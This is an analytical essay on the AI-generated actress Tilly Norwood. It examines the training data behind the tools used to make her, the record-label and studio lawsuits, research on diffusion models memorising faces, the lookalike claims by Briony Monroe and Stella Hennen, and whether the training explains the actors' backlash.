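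YouTube creators can't opt out of Google's AI training, according to the OECD's *Google Uses YouTube Videos to Train AI Without Creators' Consent* (2025), though they can refuse training by certain outside companies, such as Amazon. Newsio's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025), which carries more of the CNBC article, adds that Google promises to take legal responsibility if a customer's Veo output faces a copyright challenge. A studio with that protection has less reason to ask what Veo was trained on.

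Much of Tilly's acting in 2025 came from Veo 3, which Google trained on YouTube videos. That is the best-established public fact about the training behind her acting. No court appears to have ruled on whether Google may use YouTube videos to train its models. Photographers and illustrators sued the company in 2024 over Imagen, but their case concerns still pictures.

### Suno and the record labels

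The best-documented training data behind Tilly is the music used to train Suno. In June 2024, the three major record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno for copying their recordings. That August, Suno answered that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reports that on 1 September 2026 the company formally admitted taking audio from YouTube with a downloading program called YT-DLP. Suno also admitted showing its model "tens of millions" of recordings from publicly available sources.

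A hacker who broke into Suno provided more detail. According to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, the stolen code appears to date from 2023 and 2024 and includes notes on the size of each audio collection. The collections listed in one file total about 382,000 hours. About 70 per cent of that seems to come from YouTube Music, and most of the rest is from Pond5, a stock library. At three and a half minutes a track, the total would be about 6.5 million recordings. That is well short of the tens of millions Suno admits to, so the file probably lists only part of the data.

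MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* is relevant to Tilly's singing voice because it reports that the hacked files suggest Suno trained its vocal models on a cappella versions of songs from YouTube. These recordings are ideal for learning how a singer breathes or slides up to a note because no instruments obscure the voice.

Suno denies that any of this was illegal. Its main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Suno argues that the copying happens out of public view and is done to create a new product that doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. The two sides agree on much of what Suno did, but whether the law allows it is unsettled.

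Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and licensed its music to the company. Universal and Sony continued their case over 560 recordings and, in August 2026, won permission to add a claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's technical protections. The judge didn't let them add some 61,000 more recordings. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that Universal and Sony filed a separate suit over 60,202 recordings on 18 September.

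The labels want up to $150,000 for each of the 560 recordings in the first suit, or $84 million in total. At the same rate, damages in the second suit could reach about $9 billion. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent, which it says could reduce the damages to $200 a work, or about $12 million for the second suit.

Suno repeated its YouTube admission on 20 October, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Ten days later, it asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until the judge rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). In November, owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued Suno, according to Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026).

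Suno launched its new v6 family of models on 9 September 2026, with Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe as partners, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno shares revenue with the rights holders under the agreements. In Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*, a Suno executive said the company had trained v6 "from the ground up" on different data, including licensed music and user data.

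The labels don't accept that this solved the problem. They claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* may explain how. It lists user content as a source and says the volume of data is consistent with the number of songs Suno's service has generated. If v6 learned from songs the older models made, it learned indirectly from the recordings Suno scraped to train those models.

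That dispute doesn't affect "Take the Lead", which came out in March 2026, six months before v6. An older Suno model must have made the song, and that model's training data almost certainly included recordings by professional singers. Warner had a licensing deal with Suno by then, but Universal and Sony did not.

### Seedance and the film studios

Seedance is the tool that Hollywood has attacked most directly, and there is much less evidence about what it learned from. After ByteDance released version 2.0 in February 2026, Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, accused it of "unauthorised use of US copyrighted works on a massive scale" (quoted in Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood*). Sony Pictures asked ByteDance to remove its works from the training data, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash*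 (2026). The request implies that the data included Sony's works, but Sony could not check this. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data as undisclosed.

The association and ByteDance reached an agreement in August. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that it covers Seedance and an image model, Seedream. *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a memorandum of understanding, so it is not a court finding about ByteDance's conduct. A company can also agree to stop a model from producing Spider-Man without revealing how the model learned to depict him.

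ByteDance also faces a lawsuit in California from YouTube creators, who allege that it scraped millions of their videos to train video generators. In early October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that the judge ruled the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that ByteDance got around at least some of YouTube's protections. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that any scraping took place. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names MagicVideo, another ByteDance model, as an example of what the suit covers.

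Particle6 used Seedance in July 2025, before version 2.0 existed. The studios' complaints and the creators' suit therefore don't provide direct evidence about the version that helped animate the sketch, although ByteDance may well have reused data from one model to the next.

### Runway, ElevenLabs and ChatGPT

The most specific evidence about films concerns Runway. In July 2024, 404 Media reported on a leaked Runway spreadsheet that listed many YouTube channels, including those of Disney, Netflix, Pixar and Sony, and contained a few links to sites with pirated films. A former employee said Runway had used the channel list to collect training videos for its Gen-3 model. 404 Media couldn't confirm that every video on the list was used for training. Runway had newer models by the time Particle6 used it to make copies and variations of characters in 2025, and those models may have been trained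 on different data. Visual artists have also sued Runway over Stable Diffusion, an image model it helped to develop.

ElevenLabs discloses more about its use of customers' data than about the recordings it first trained on. Its *CCPA Notice at Collection*, a privacy notice for Californians, lists AI research and development among the company's uses of personal information. A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *ElevenLabs Privacy Policy* allows the company to train on voice recordings that customers create or upload. In 2024, two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs, alleging that it had used their recordings to build voices it offered to customers. The parties settled without a court ruling on the allegation.

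In January 2024, OpenAI told a committee of the British parliament that it would be impossible to train leading AI models without copyrighted material. The New York Times and several groups of authors had already sued it over its use of their work. ChatGPT wrote the first version of the sketch's script and writes the interactive Tilly's answers, so this dispute is mainly about writers' work and has little to do with what the video models learned from actors.

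### What half-dressed pictures can reveal

Little has been disclosed about the training data, so people try to infer it from what the tools produce. In her profile, Brodesser-Akner described most of the early Tillys as "too porny" and wrote that the generator seemed to have learned from the most plentiful material online, pornography and home videos on YouTube. She suggested that this "could account for" the pictures.

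A good way to test such an inference is to ask how likely the pictures would be if it were wrong. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the pictures if the data included pornography ÷ chance if it didn't).

If the training data included pornography, the chance of getting these pictures might be 90 per cent. If it didn't, the chance might still be 60 per cent, because advertising, swimwear photographs and film posters also show plenty of half-dressed women, and one of van der Velden's prompts asked for a semitransparent dress. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that the data included pornography should then move to 60 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but the pictures can't be strong evidence if ordinary glamour photography would produce nearly as many of them.

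OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 3, which may have generated the early faces, supports this. The company filtered explicit sexual material out of the training data, but reported that an early version still sometimes made racy pictures without being prompted to.

Google's researchers wrote in 2022 that LAION-400M, one of the collections used to train the first Imagen, was known to contain pornography. They found this by examining the collection. Their statement doesn't cover Imagen 4, which came out after van der Velden had chosen Tilly's face.

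The pictures provide even less support for the part about home videos, since nothing about a woman on a bed suggests that the model learned from a family's holiday footage. Google has confirmed that it trains Veo on YouTube, but *Veo*, its technical report on version 3, says that the model has "a bias for generating cinematic footage", with frequent cuts and dramatic camera angles. The output therefore doesn't look like a typical sample of what people upload. Google may have selected the most professional-looking videos or adjusted the model afterwards to suit viewers' tastes. In either case, what is common in the output may not have been common in the data.

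Some output is much better evidence of what a model was trained on. Stable Diffusion sometimes put a garbled version of the photo agency Getty Images' watermark on its pictures, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without training on Getty's photographs. The Seedance clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise would be good evidence that the training data included pictures of both men, if the clip's maker supplied no reference images. Images of half-dressed women have too many possible sources to show what a model was trained on.

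### Whether professional performances were in the data

SAG-AFTRA alleges that the program behind Tilly learned from "countless professional performers." That is true only if video models need a lot of footage of people, films and television are a good source of it, and the developers of Tilly's tools used such material.

Black Forest Labs reports training FLUX 3 on a million hours of video, which would take 114 years to watch nonstop. No developer has published what share of its training video shows people, but a model couldn't learn to animate a face without footage of many faces moving.

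Films and television are an obvious source of training data because they contain well-lit close-ups of people expressing many emotions. YouTube also has millions of hours of people talking to a camera, and Black Forest Labs paid vendors to make videos for FLUX 3. In principle, a developer could train a video model without any Hollywood films, though the model might then be worse at the style of acting Particle6 wants.

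Whether particular developers used professional performances is the weakest part of the argument, and the evidence varies by tool.

| Tool | Large amounts of footage or recordings of people | Professional performances among them |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Google confirms using YouTube videos | Very likely, but Google hasn't confirmed it |
| Runway | The leaked list points to it | Strong evidence for Gen-3, less for later models |
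| Seedance | Almost certain from what the model can do | Studios allege it |
| Suno | Suno admits it | Almost certain, for singers |
| ElevenLabs | Almost certain from what the model can do | Two narrators alleged it, then settled |

Imagen and Flux made still pictures for the sketch, so they could have learned from photographs of actors but not from the movement in a performance. Tavus animates a face, but there is too little information to place it in the table.

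Veo very probably learned from videos of professional performers, because studios upload trailers to YouTube and broadcasters upload clips of dramas and talk shows. If there were only 1,000 such videos and Google trained Veo on a random 1 per cent of YouTube's catalogue, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Google doesn't pick at random, and its agreements with media companies could exclude some studios' videos. But keeping out every professional performer would have taken a deliberate and very thorough effort, which Google has never claimed to have made. Van der Velden's Miss Holland sketches are on YouTube too, so Veo may have learned a little from her.

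The union's claim is therefore very probably true of the tools taken together. The evidence is strongest for the singers behind one song and weaker for actors, whom the claim was mainly about. No public evidence links a particular film to the models Particle6 used for the sketch. A model can learn from a performance without reproducing it, so the claim could be true even if no single performer is recognisable in Tilly.

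### The claim that van der Velden uses only licensed material

The Ankler wrote that van der Velden "works only with licensed material" in the introduction to its November 2025 interview. The article also divides the AI industry into good and bad actors. It counts Runway and Adobe among the good ones, which it describes as working with licensed data. It uses OpenAI as the main example of a bad one because OpenAI's video app, Sora 2, had launched with characters from Disney and other studios.

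The software list that Broadcast International had published four months earlier doesn't fit this description. It includes ChatGPT, which is made by the company that The Ankler criticises. It also includes Runway, which has some licensing deals, but the leaked spreadsheet makes it a poor example of a developer that relies on licensed data. The list includes Adobe for editing and repairing sound, but it omits Firefly, the image generator that Adobe promotes as trained on licensed and public-domain pictures.

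Google could call Veo 3's training data licensed, because people who upload videos to YouTube accept terms that give the company a broad licence to use them. An actor in one of those videos would probably disagree, since the uploader may not have had the right to license it.

Particle6 could have used models whose makers said they had trained them only on licensed material. By July 2025, Moonvalley was selling one such video model, Marey, and the Israeli company Bria offered image models of the same kind. These models might have produced worse results.

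Van der Velden's comments don't suggest she chose her tools by their training data. Asked about it for Broadcast International's article, she said payment was "something between the tech companies and the rights holders", and that she didn't ask directors whether they had paid for everything that trained them. The Ankler's sentence may still be true of what her team puts into the tools.

If the claim was meant to cover the tools themselves, it was wrong about "Take the Lead". In August 2024, Suno told the court hearing Universal and Sony's lawsuit against it that it had trained on nearly all the decent-quality music it could find online. The lawsuit was still going when Particle6 released the video in March 2026.

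## Whether she is a composite of real performers

The tools used to make Tilly were very probably trained on the work of professional performers, but that doesn't settle whether any of them are visible in her. Many critics assume they are. Smith (2025), in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*, quotes Mara Wilson, who starred in *Matilda* as a child, on the "hundreds of living young women whose faces were composited together". Wilson asked why nobody could have hired one of them. Tom's Guide reported critics' argument that Tilly is "essentially a composite puppet", assembled from real actors' copyrighted work.

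People who call her a composite could mean that the software joined one woman's eyes to another's mouth, that it blended what it learned from a great many faces into a new one, or that it produced a near copy of one person. Tilly might also look like some people by chance, as strangers sometimes do. A chance resemblance wouldn't make her a composite, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell from copying.

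Van der Velden told The Ankler that it was "not necessarily true" that Tilly was based on people's likeness. She told de Jong that the studio had deliberately created an original character to avoid violating anyone's likeness.

### What a model keeps from its training pictures

A finished diffusion model consists of weights. It has no store of eyes and mouths to cut and paste, and no room for one. Stable Diffusion, an early open model, has about 890 million weights and learned from roughly 160 million pictures. At four bytes a weight, that is about 22 bytes per picture, while even a small compressed photograph takes up tens of thousands of bytes. A model could still hold a few pictures almost completely if it kept very little of the rest.

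Oddly, the mathematics of training pushes a model towards copying. To remove noise from its training pictures as accurately as possible, a model would have to calculate a weighted average of them:

best guess = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ + …

Here x₁, x₂, … are the training pictures, and s₁, s₂, … are their shares, which add up to 1. Each share is proportional to exp(−d² ÷ 2b²), where b is the amount of noise and d is the gap between the noisy picture and a·x, the training picture faded to match.

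Suppose there are only two training pictures, each a single dot, with brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.8. Early on, when a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, a noisy value of 0.48 gives them shares of about 47 and 53 per cent, so the best guess is a blend, 0.52. Near the end, when a is 0.995 and b is 0.1, a noisy value of 0.79 gives the brighter dot a share of more than 99.999 per cent, so the best guess is 0.8, an exact copy of that training picture.

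A model that followed this formula perfectly would start with a blend of all its training faces and always end up copying one of them. Real models usually produce a new face because they learn only a smoother approximation of the formula. Tilly's face is therefore probably a statistical blend of far more people than the hundreds Wilson mentioned, but it could still be a near copy of one person if the approximation wasn't smooth enough.

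### How often models copy

In the best-known experiment, reported in January 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini tried to recover training pictures from Stable Diffusion. They picked the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates in its training data and used each caption as a prompt 500 times, which gave them 175 million images. If the model had memorised a picture, it should repeatedly produce nearly the same image from different random noise, so they looked for groups of nearly identical images. They found 94 copies by automatic comparison and 109 when they also checked by eye.

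That is about three in every 10,000 of the pictures the model was most likely to have memorised. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 duplicates in the training data. However, 58 per cent of the copies were photographs of a recognisable person, so the low rate is less reassuring for performers than it seems.

Carlini's team also tested Google's first Imagen model on 500 of the most unusual pictures in its training data. The model reproduced three of them, although each appeared only once. The team found no copies when it used the same approach on 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion's data. So duplication is the usual cause of copying, but a model can also copy an unusual photograph that appears only once in its training data.

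Later experiments with faces help explain why copying is uncommon in large models. In work that appeared at a 2024 conference, Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on small pictures of celebrities, with no picture shared between the two models. Models trained on only a handful of pictures reproduced them. When each model was trained on 100,000 pictures, the two made almost the same new face from the same starting noise. That face can't have depended much on any one picture, since the models had learned from different ones. However, the collection has about 20 pictures of each celebrity, so the models may well have learned from some of the same people.

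In 2025, Tony Bonnaire and colleagues also trained models on small pictures of celebrity faces. The training needed to make good faces stayed about the same however many pictures they used, but the training needed before the model began to copy grew in proportion to the number of pictures. With 100,000 faces, copying should therefore begin after about 100 times as much training as with 1,000. A developer with a very large collection can stop training long before most copying begins.

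Other studies show that the risk remains. In 2024, Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel examined six collections of synthetic faces, which developers use to train face-recognition software without photographs of real people. In all six, they found faces that closely matched real ones used to train the generators. In 2025, Antoni Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that methods for removing memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion often only hid them. Slightly changing the numbers that represent the prompt brought the copies back. An outsider who tries many prompts and finds no copies therefore can't conclude that the model has memorised none.

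Video models can copy movement as well as appearance. In 2024, Chen Chen and colleagues measured the two kinds of copying separately and recovered training videos from every open video model they tested. A video model could in principle give Tilly somebody's gesture without that person's face.

These experiments didn't test Veo 3 or DALL·E 3, and commercial developers now commonly remove duplicates from their training data. The experiments also mostly looked for copied pictures rather than copied faces. A model trained on thousands of different photographs of a famous woman can draw her in a new pose without reproducing any of them.

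That probably happened during the search for Tilly. Many of the rejected faces looked like Kim Kardashian, and Brodesser-Akner adds that one looked like Lara Croft, the video-game heroine, and another like a mixture of the two. When a prompt that doesn't name Kardashian keeps producing faces like hers, the repetition is similar to the clumps Carlini's team looked for.

Van der Velden could throw those pictures out because she recognised the faces. This makes the final Tilly less likely to be a near copy of a star, and viewers don't agree on which star she resembles. The Miami Hurricane's *Hollywood’s next actress was just rendered* (2025) called her a blend of Ana de Armas, Madison Beer and Emilia Clarke. But van der Velden couldn't have spotted a likeness to someone she had never seen.

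### Briony Monroe and Stella Hennen

Two such people have come forward. Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old Scottish actress, told The Scotsman on 1 October 2025 that she believed Tilly was partly based on her. According to ITV's *Meet Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated actress facing backlash in Hollywood*, she pointed to one promotional picture and said a scene in Tilly's showreel copied her mannerisms. Her union, Equity, contacted the studio on her behalf.

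Particle6 replied that it had not used Monroe's face, voice or personal data "in any way" to create Tilly. It told ITV that it had developed Tilly "entirely from scratch" and was working with Equity to address any concerns.

In STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'*, Monroe said she had to sit down when she saw the medieval-themed picture. She also said that Tilly "changes in every single clip and picture", which weakens the case that Tilly in general is a copy of her but doesn't rule out copying in that one picture. The model may draw on different training pictures for each new costume and pose.

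Monroe has acted in several low-budget fantasy films, including *Dragon Knight* (2021). If stills or trailers from them were in the training data, a prompt for a young woman in medieval dress could have given them more influence than usual. The costume and hair could equally make two women look more alike than they are. Nobody has publicly shown that pictures of Monroe were in the data, or published a comparison of the mannerisms detailed enough to test that part of her claim.

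The second person is Stella Hennen, a 20-year-old musician in Nashville. IBTimes UK's *This TikTok Musician Could Be AI Actress Tilly Norwood's Real-Life Double* reports that people began sending her pictures of Tilly, and that she thought a friend's video was a prank. Her TikTok video calling Tilly her doppelgänger had almost 700,000 views when the article appeared. She meant it to be light-hearted, but the comments changed her mind, and she later called having an AI double "disturbing and scary". Many commenters urged her to sue, and one argued that a lawsuit would force the studio to show how it made Tilly.

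Van der Velden gave Slate much the same denial that Monroe had received. Hennen said she had contacted her management and a lawyer.

In November 2025, STV News reported that Equity had sought legal advice for Monroe and that Particle6 called the resemblance a coincidence. No lawsuit, settlement or finding in either case appears to have become public by early December 2026. That could be because lawyers thought the claims were weak, the parties settled privately, or nobody could get the evidence.

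Particle6 denies that Monroe's image was used "in any way", but it can't know this, because other companies chose the training data. Van der Velden told de Jong that what those companies train on "is not always fully transparent". The studio can know whether anyone on its staff uploaded a photograph of Monroe or typed her name into a prompt, and there is no evidence that anyone did.

Equity is also supporting the voice artist Gayanne Potter, whose case is easier to trace. Potter believes that the company Readspeaker used her recordings to make its "Iona" voice, which Scottish train passengers hear. She acknowledges recording for Readspeaker, and the company says it has a contract with her, but they disagree about what she agreed to. Monroe and Hennen have no such link to Particle6, only a resemblance to Norwood.

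### How many lookalikes to expect by chance

Resemblance is weak evidence if any generated face would have lookalikes. The expected number is simply

expected lookalikes = N × p,

where N is the number of people and p is the chance that a random one of them looks enough like the face to count.

Developers often set face-recognition software to produce about one false match per million comparisons between different people. That is a convenient middle value for p, although pairs of young women with similar ancestry produce false matches more often than random pairs. The table uses round numbers: 5 million young women in Britain, a billion in the world, and a hypothetical group of 10,000 young professional actresses.

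| Chance that one person counts as a lookalike | Britain | World | 10,000 actresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 100,000 | 1 |

Even by the strictest of these standards, Tilly should have about 100 lookalikes in the world. Hundreds of thousands of people saw Hennen's video, and many more saw Tilly in the news, so it would have been surprising if nobody had recognised a friend. Finding a lookalike is therefore almost no evidence of copying.

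If Monroe matched Tilly at the one-in-a-million standard, coincidence would start to look doubtful as an explanation, because the chance of finding any such match among 10,000 actresses would be only about 1 per cent. But friends comparing photographs apply a much looser standard, and Tilly's face varies between pictures, which gives them many chances to find a match. If her pictures show 20 noticeably different faces, the expected number of matching actresses at the one-in-100,000 standard rises from 0.1 to 2.

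The research that seems to point the other way concerns exact matches between measured heads. Teghan Lucas and Maciej Henneberg compared the faces of nearly 4,000 American soldiers in 2015 and estimated the chance of two people sharing the same eight measurements at less than one in a trillion. Monroe and Hennen claim only that certain pictures look strikingly like them, which is far more common.

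Tilly probably has more lookalikes than most people. Van der Velden preferred a girl-next-door look of no single ethnic background, and a face chosen that way is more likely to seem familiar to many people.

### Rights over footage and rights over a face

Even proof of copying might not give an actor a copyright claim, because the copyright in a film usually belongs to its producer and the copyright in a photograph to the photographer. A studio could license a whole series for AI training, and the actors might have no copyright to enforce, although their contracts could still give them a say in the licensing.

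Courts also disagree about whether a trained model is itself a copy. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in a case brought by Getty Images that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store Getty's pictures. Getty got permission to appeal in December. A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich decided that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models did count as copies.

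A right over one's likeness protects the person shown, even if someone else owns the footage. Many American states have such a right, usually called a right of publicity, and it can cover more than an exact copy of a face. In 1992, an American appeals court allowed Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, to sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a game-show board. Viewers knew the robot was meant to suggest White, though nobody could have mistaken it for her.

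A claim over Tilly would be harder, because there is no sign that Particle6 wanted her to remind people of Monroe or Hennen. Hennen lives in Tennessee, where the 2024 ELVIS Act protects everyone's likeness and voice, but it applies to people who knowingly use them. The law would be hard to apply if a model reproduced Hennen's face without anyone at the studio realising.

Britain has no general right of this kind, so Monroe would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. One is passing off, which Rihanna used to win a case against Topshop over a T-shirt with her picture on it. She had to show that shoppers would think she had endorsed the shirt, which would be hard for a little-known performer. British performers also have rights over recordings of their performances, but these don't stop someone from imitating a performance. Unless a model had copied a recording of Monroe, her mannerisms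 would probably have no protection.

Actors are trying to change this. According to TechRadar's *Hollywood actors demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*, Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen were among those who signed an open letter asking for "personality rights". Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government to take* (2026) reported the appeal on 30 November. The letter is about deepfakes, which imitate a known person, usually on purpose. A new right against deepfakes might not help someone whose face appears in a model's output by accident.

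### A test that could settle it

A face search of the training data would come closest to an answer. The developer would use face-recognition software to compare Tilly's approved pictures, and the medieval one, with every face in the data, then list the closest matches. Some matches would be close by chance in a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures, so the developer should run the same search with, say, 1,000 real women whose pictures were not in the data. There would be reason to suspect a near copy if Tilly's best match was much closer than all of theirs, but not if it was no closer than theirs usually were.

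People would then have to check the best matches, and most people are bad at this. According to written evidence on the UK Parliament website, people have an average error rate of 50 per cent when deciding which faces on a list of candidates match the one they are looking for. Two groups do better with unfamiliar faces, according to a guide to facial comparison published by NIST, the American standards agency: trained examiners and "super-recognizers", who have an unusual natural ability. Monroe's friends and Hennen's commenters are poor judges by comparison, especially since they already knew what they were expected to see.

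The search can't measure a blend of many faces. If a million women each had a tiny influence on Tilly's face, none of them would stand out, although the critics' complaint about unpaid work would apply to all of them. To find out how much one person contributed, the developer would have to retrain the model without that person's pictures and see how the face changed. That would be very expensive, and the face would probably hardly change.

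Only the company that built the original image generator could run the full search, and Particle6 would first have to name the generator. OpenAI ran a similar search in 2022 for DALL·E 2. It removed duplicates from the training data, generated images from 50,000 prompts and searched the whole dataset for copies of them, and it reported finding none. That search looked for copied pictures, so OpenAI would need to add face recognition if Particle6 used one of its models, but it shows that the full search is practical.

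Outsiders can do much less. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how Belgian fact-checkers used PimEyes, a face-search site, to look for other pictures of a man in military uniform. Anyone could search for Tilly's face on the same site. A close match would identify a lookalike on the public web, but it wouldn't show that the lookalike's picture was in the training data. *Support Artists Not Algorithms*, an article on Loyola Law School's entertainment law review site, points out that so much data is now in use that its original source is hard to establish.

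Performers can put pressure on developers through British data protection law, which lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them. In October 2025 Equity threatened to organise such requests in bulk. A developer might reply that it can't identify one person among millions of unlabelled pictures, though it could do so with a face search. A court could order more disclosure. In the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers were able to inspect training data under controlled conditions.

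Particle6 could run a smaller test itself. If it still has the 2,000 or so early pictures, it could use face-recognition software to look for women who keep reappearing in them. The Kardashian faces should form one group. If the final Tilly belongs to a different group, and the pictures in that group were made separately without using hers as a starting point, the studio would have good reason to find out who that woman is.

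## Whether the training story explains the backlash

Two people have said publicly that Tilly Norwood looks like them. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objects that the models behind her learned from performers who never agreed to it, and that producers will use the result to avoid hiring actors. Those objections would apply even if no performer were recognisable in her. In July 2026, Tom's Guide claimed that the studio's silence about its dataset was "driving a massive industry backlash". The union's complaint could be valid even if Tom's Guide is wrong about what made people angry.

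### The union's argument and van der Velden's replies

In its statement of 30 September 2025, which Smith quotes, the union said the training took place "without permission or compensation". It also said Tilly "creates the problem of using stolen performances to put actors out of work". These claims give three premises for concluding that the use of Tilly wrongs performers. Van der Velden has answered each of them. The union doesn't seem to have replied to her point by point, so the last column draws on its statement and its later bargaining with the studios.

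| The union's premise | Van der Velden's reply | The union's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tilly depends on models that learned from performers' work | Directors learn from other people's work too, and nobody asks whether they licensed it | Tilly has "no life experience to draw from" |
| The performers neither agreed nor received payment | That is for technology companies and rights holders to settle | The union should have a say when studios license performances for training |
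| The result competes with the performers | Tilly takes no human's role, and cheaper productions create work | Producers need a financial reason to keep hiring people |

The comparison with a director has some force, because actors learn by watching other actors, often to compete with them, and people don't call that theft. The union therefore needs to identify a relevant difference between a person learning and a model learning. Life experience isn't a very good one, because it bears on whether Tilly's work is good art, not on whether anyone took anything.

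*Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*, by Amy Hume, suggests a better distinction: a human artist's influences are limited by time, while a model can absorb more performances than any actor could. A developer also has to copy recordings to train on them, and can then sell the finished model to every producer at once, whereas a director who has studied Hitchcock makes one film at a time and expects a fee. Van der Velden weakened her own comparison in November 2025 when she agreed with The Ankler that training data should be licensed and paid for, since nobody thinks a director's memories should be.

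Her second reply leaves out the performers. The rights holders are usually studios, so Google could settle with all of them without any actor receiving anything. Particle6 also chose which tools to use, though she is right that it didn't choose their training data.

The third reply is about jobs. Bernabe (2025), in *Creator of AI actress Tilly Norwood responds to fears*, reports the creator's argument that many productions never get made because they are 20 or 30 per cent short of their budget, and that if AI lowers the cost, they go ahead and people get work.

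This could be true, but actors gain only if the share of films that AI makes possible is larger than the share of roles that go to AI characters. Suppose producers make 100 films with AI, each with ten roles, and AI characters take two roles in each. That leaves 800 roles for people. If 30 of the films would not have been made without AI, actors would otherwise have had 700 roles, so they gain 100. If only ten depended on AI, actors would otherwise have had 900 roles, so they lose 100.

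Nobody appears to have measured either share. Tom Davidson, then Particle6's new chief commercial officer, told Broadcast in July 2025 that commissioners were asking producers for "the same quality but with 25% less budget". That sounds more like cutting the budgets of productions that would have been made anyway than making additional productions possible.

*Misaligned* probably creates some work, since the film wouldn't exist without Tilly. But she still takes a role that could go to a human. An actress could play an AI character who wants to be famous, just as Haley Joel Osment played a robot boy in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*.

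### What changed between July and September 2025

There was no great outcry in July 2025, when Particle6 released the sketch and Broadcast printed the list of tools. Van der Velden told Priestley that the British response was "relaxed", because people there were used to smaller budgets. The uproar came two months later, after the talk of agents in Zurich.

The timing of the outcry fits better with alarm at the idea of agents treating Tilly as a client than with objections to secrecy about training. The training of the tools behind the sketch hadn't changed between July and September, and their makers had been secretive about it all along. If that secrecy were enough to cause the outcry, the outcry should have started in July.

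But the talks with agents weren't new in September either. Broadcast had reported them in July, in the same article that carried the line about the next Scarlett Johansson. The biggest change may have been the audience. Broadcast's readers work in British television, while Deadline put the agents in a headline for Hollywood, where many actors probably heard about Tilly, the agents and the training all at once. The "relaxed" response is also van der Velden's own recollection, and she had an obvious reason to contrast it with the Americans who "lost their minds".

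That same week, Xicoia announced its plans for digital stars, and Comics Beat says the announcement prompted the union's statement. OpenAI released its video app Sora 2 the day the statement came out. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Understanding AI Actress Tilly Norwood’s Arrival*, the researcher Arelí Rocha says Sora 2 made signing a single AI character seem unnecessary, since such characters had become so easy to make. The app may also have made actors more worried about AI characters in general.

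The actors' remarks at the time are better evidence than the dates. Tom's Guide names Emily Blunt, Melissa Barrera and Natasha Lyonne as angry about the lack of transparency, but none of their remarks cited here is about an unpublished dataset. Blunt said "Good Lord, we're screwed" and pleaded with agencies to "stop taking away our human connection". Barrera and Lyonne also criticized agencies.

Critics did raise training early, though. Mara Wilson complained about composited faces, and Whoopi Goldberg said on *The View* that AI actors had an "unfair advantage" because a human would be competing with something generated from thousands of other performers. Both accused the makers of using people's work, but neither asked for a list of training sources. Publishing one might even have made things worse, since the record labels filed their second lawsuit against Suno within weeks of its admission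 about YouTube. Particle6 has written Tilly's shame at being built from humanity into the plot of its film, which suggests the company isn't trying to hide from the accusation.

Tom's Guide was therefore probably wrong about secrecy, but that still leaves the training itself as a possible cause.

### Which uses of AI people reject

YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) is a useful test because it covers many uses of AI in one survey. YouGov questioned 1,106 American adults between 2 and 5 October 2025, within days of the outcry. The margin of error was 4 points. Some of the results follow, leaving out people who weren't sure.

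| Use of AI in making a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% |
| Re-creating dead actors | 18% | 59% |
| An AI character in a role a human would normally play | 18% | 65% |
| Replacing all actors with AI characters | 11% | 75% |

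A studio can make an explosion and an AI character with the same video model, trained on the same footage. If people objected mainly to the training, they should object to both. But 61 per cent accepted AI visual effects, while only 18 per cent accepted an AI character in a human role.

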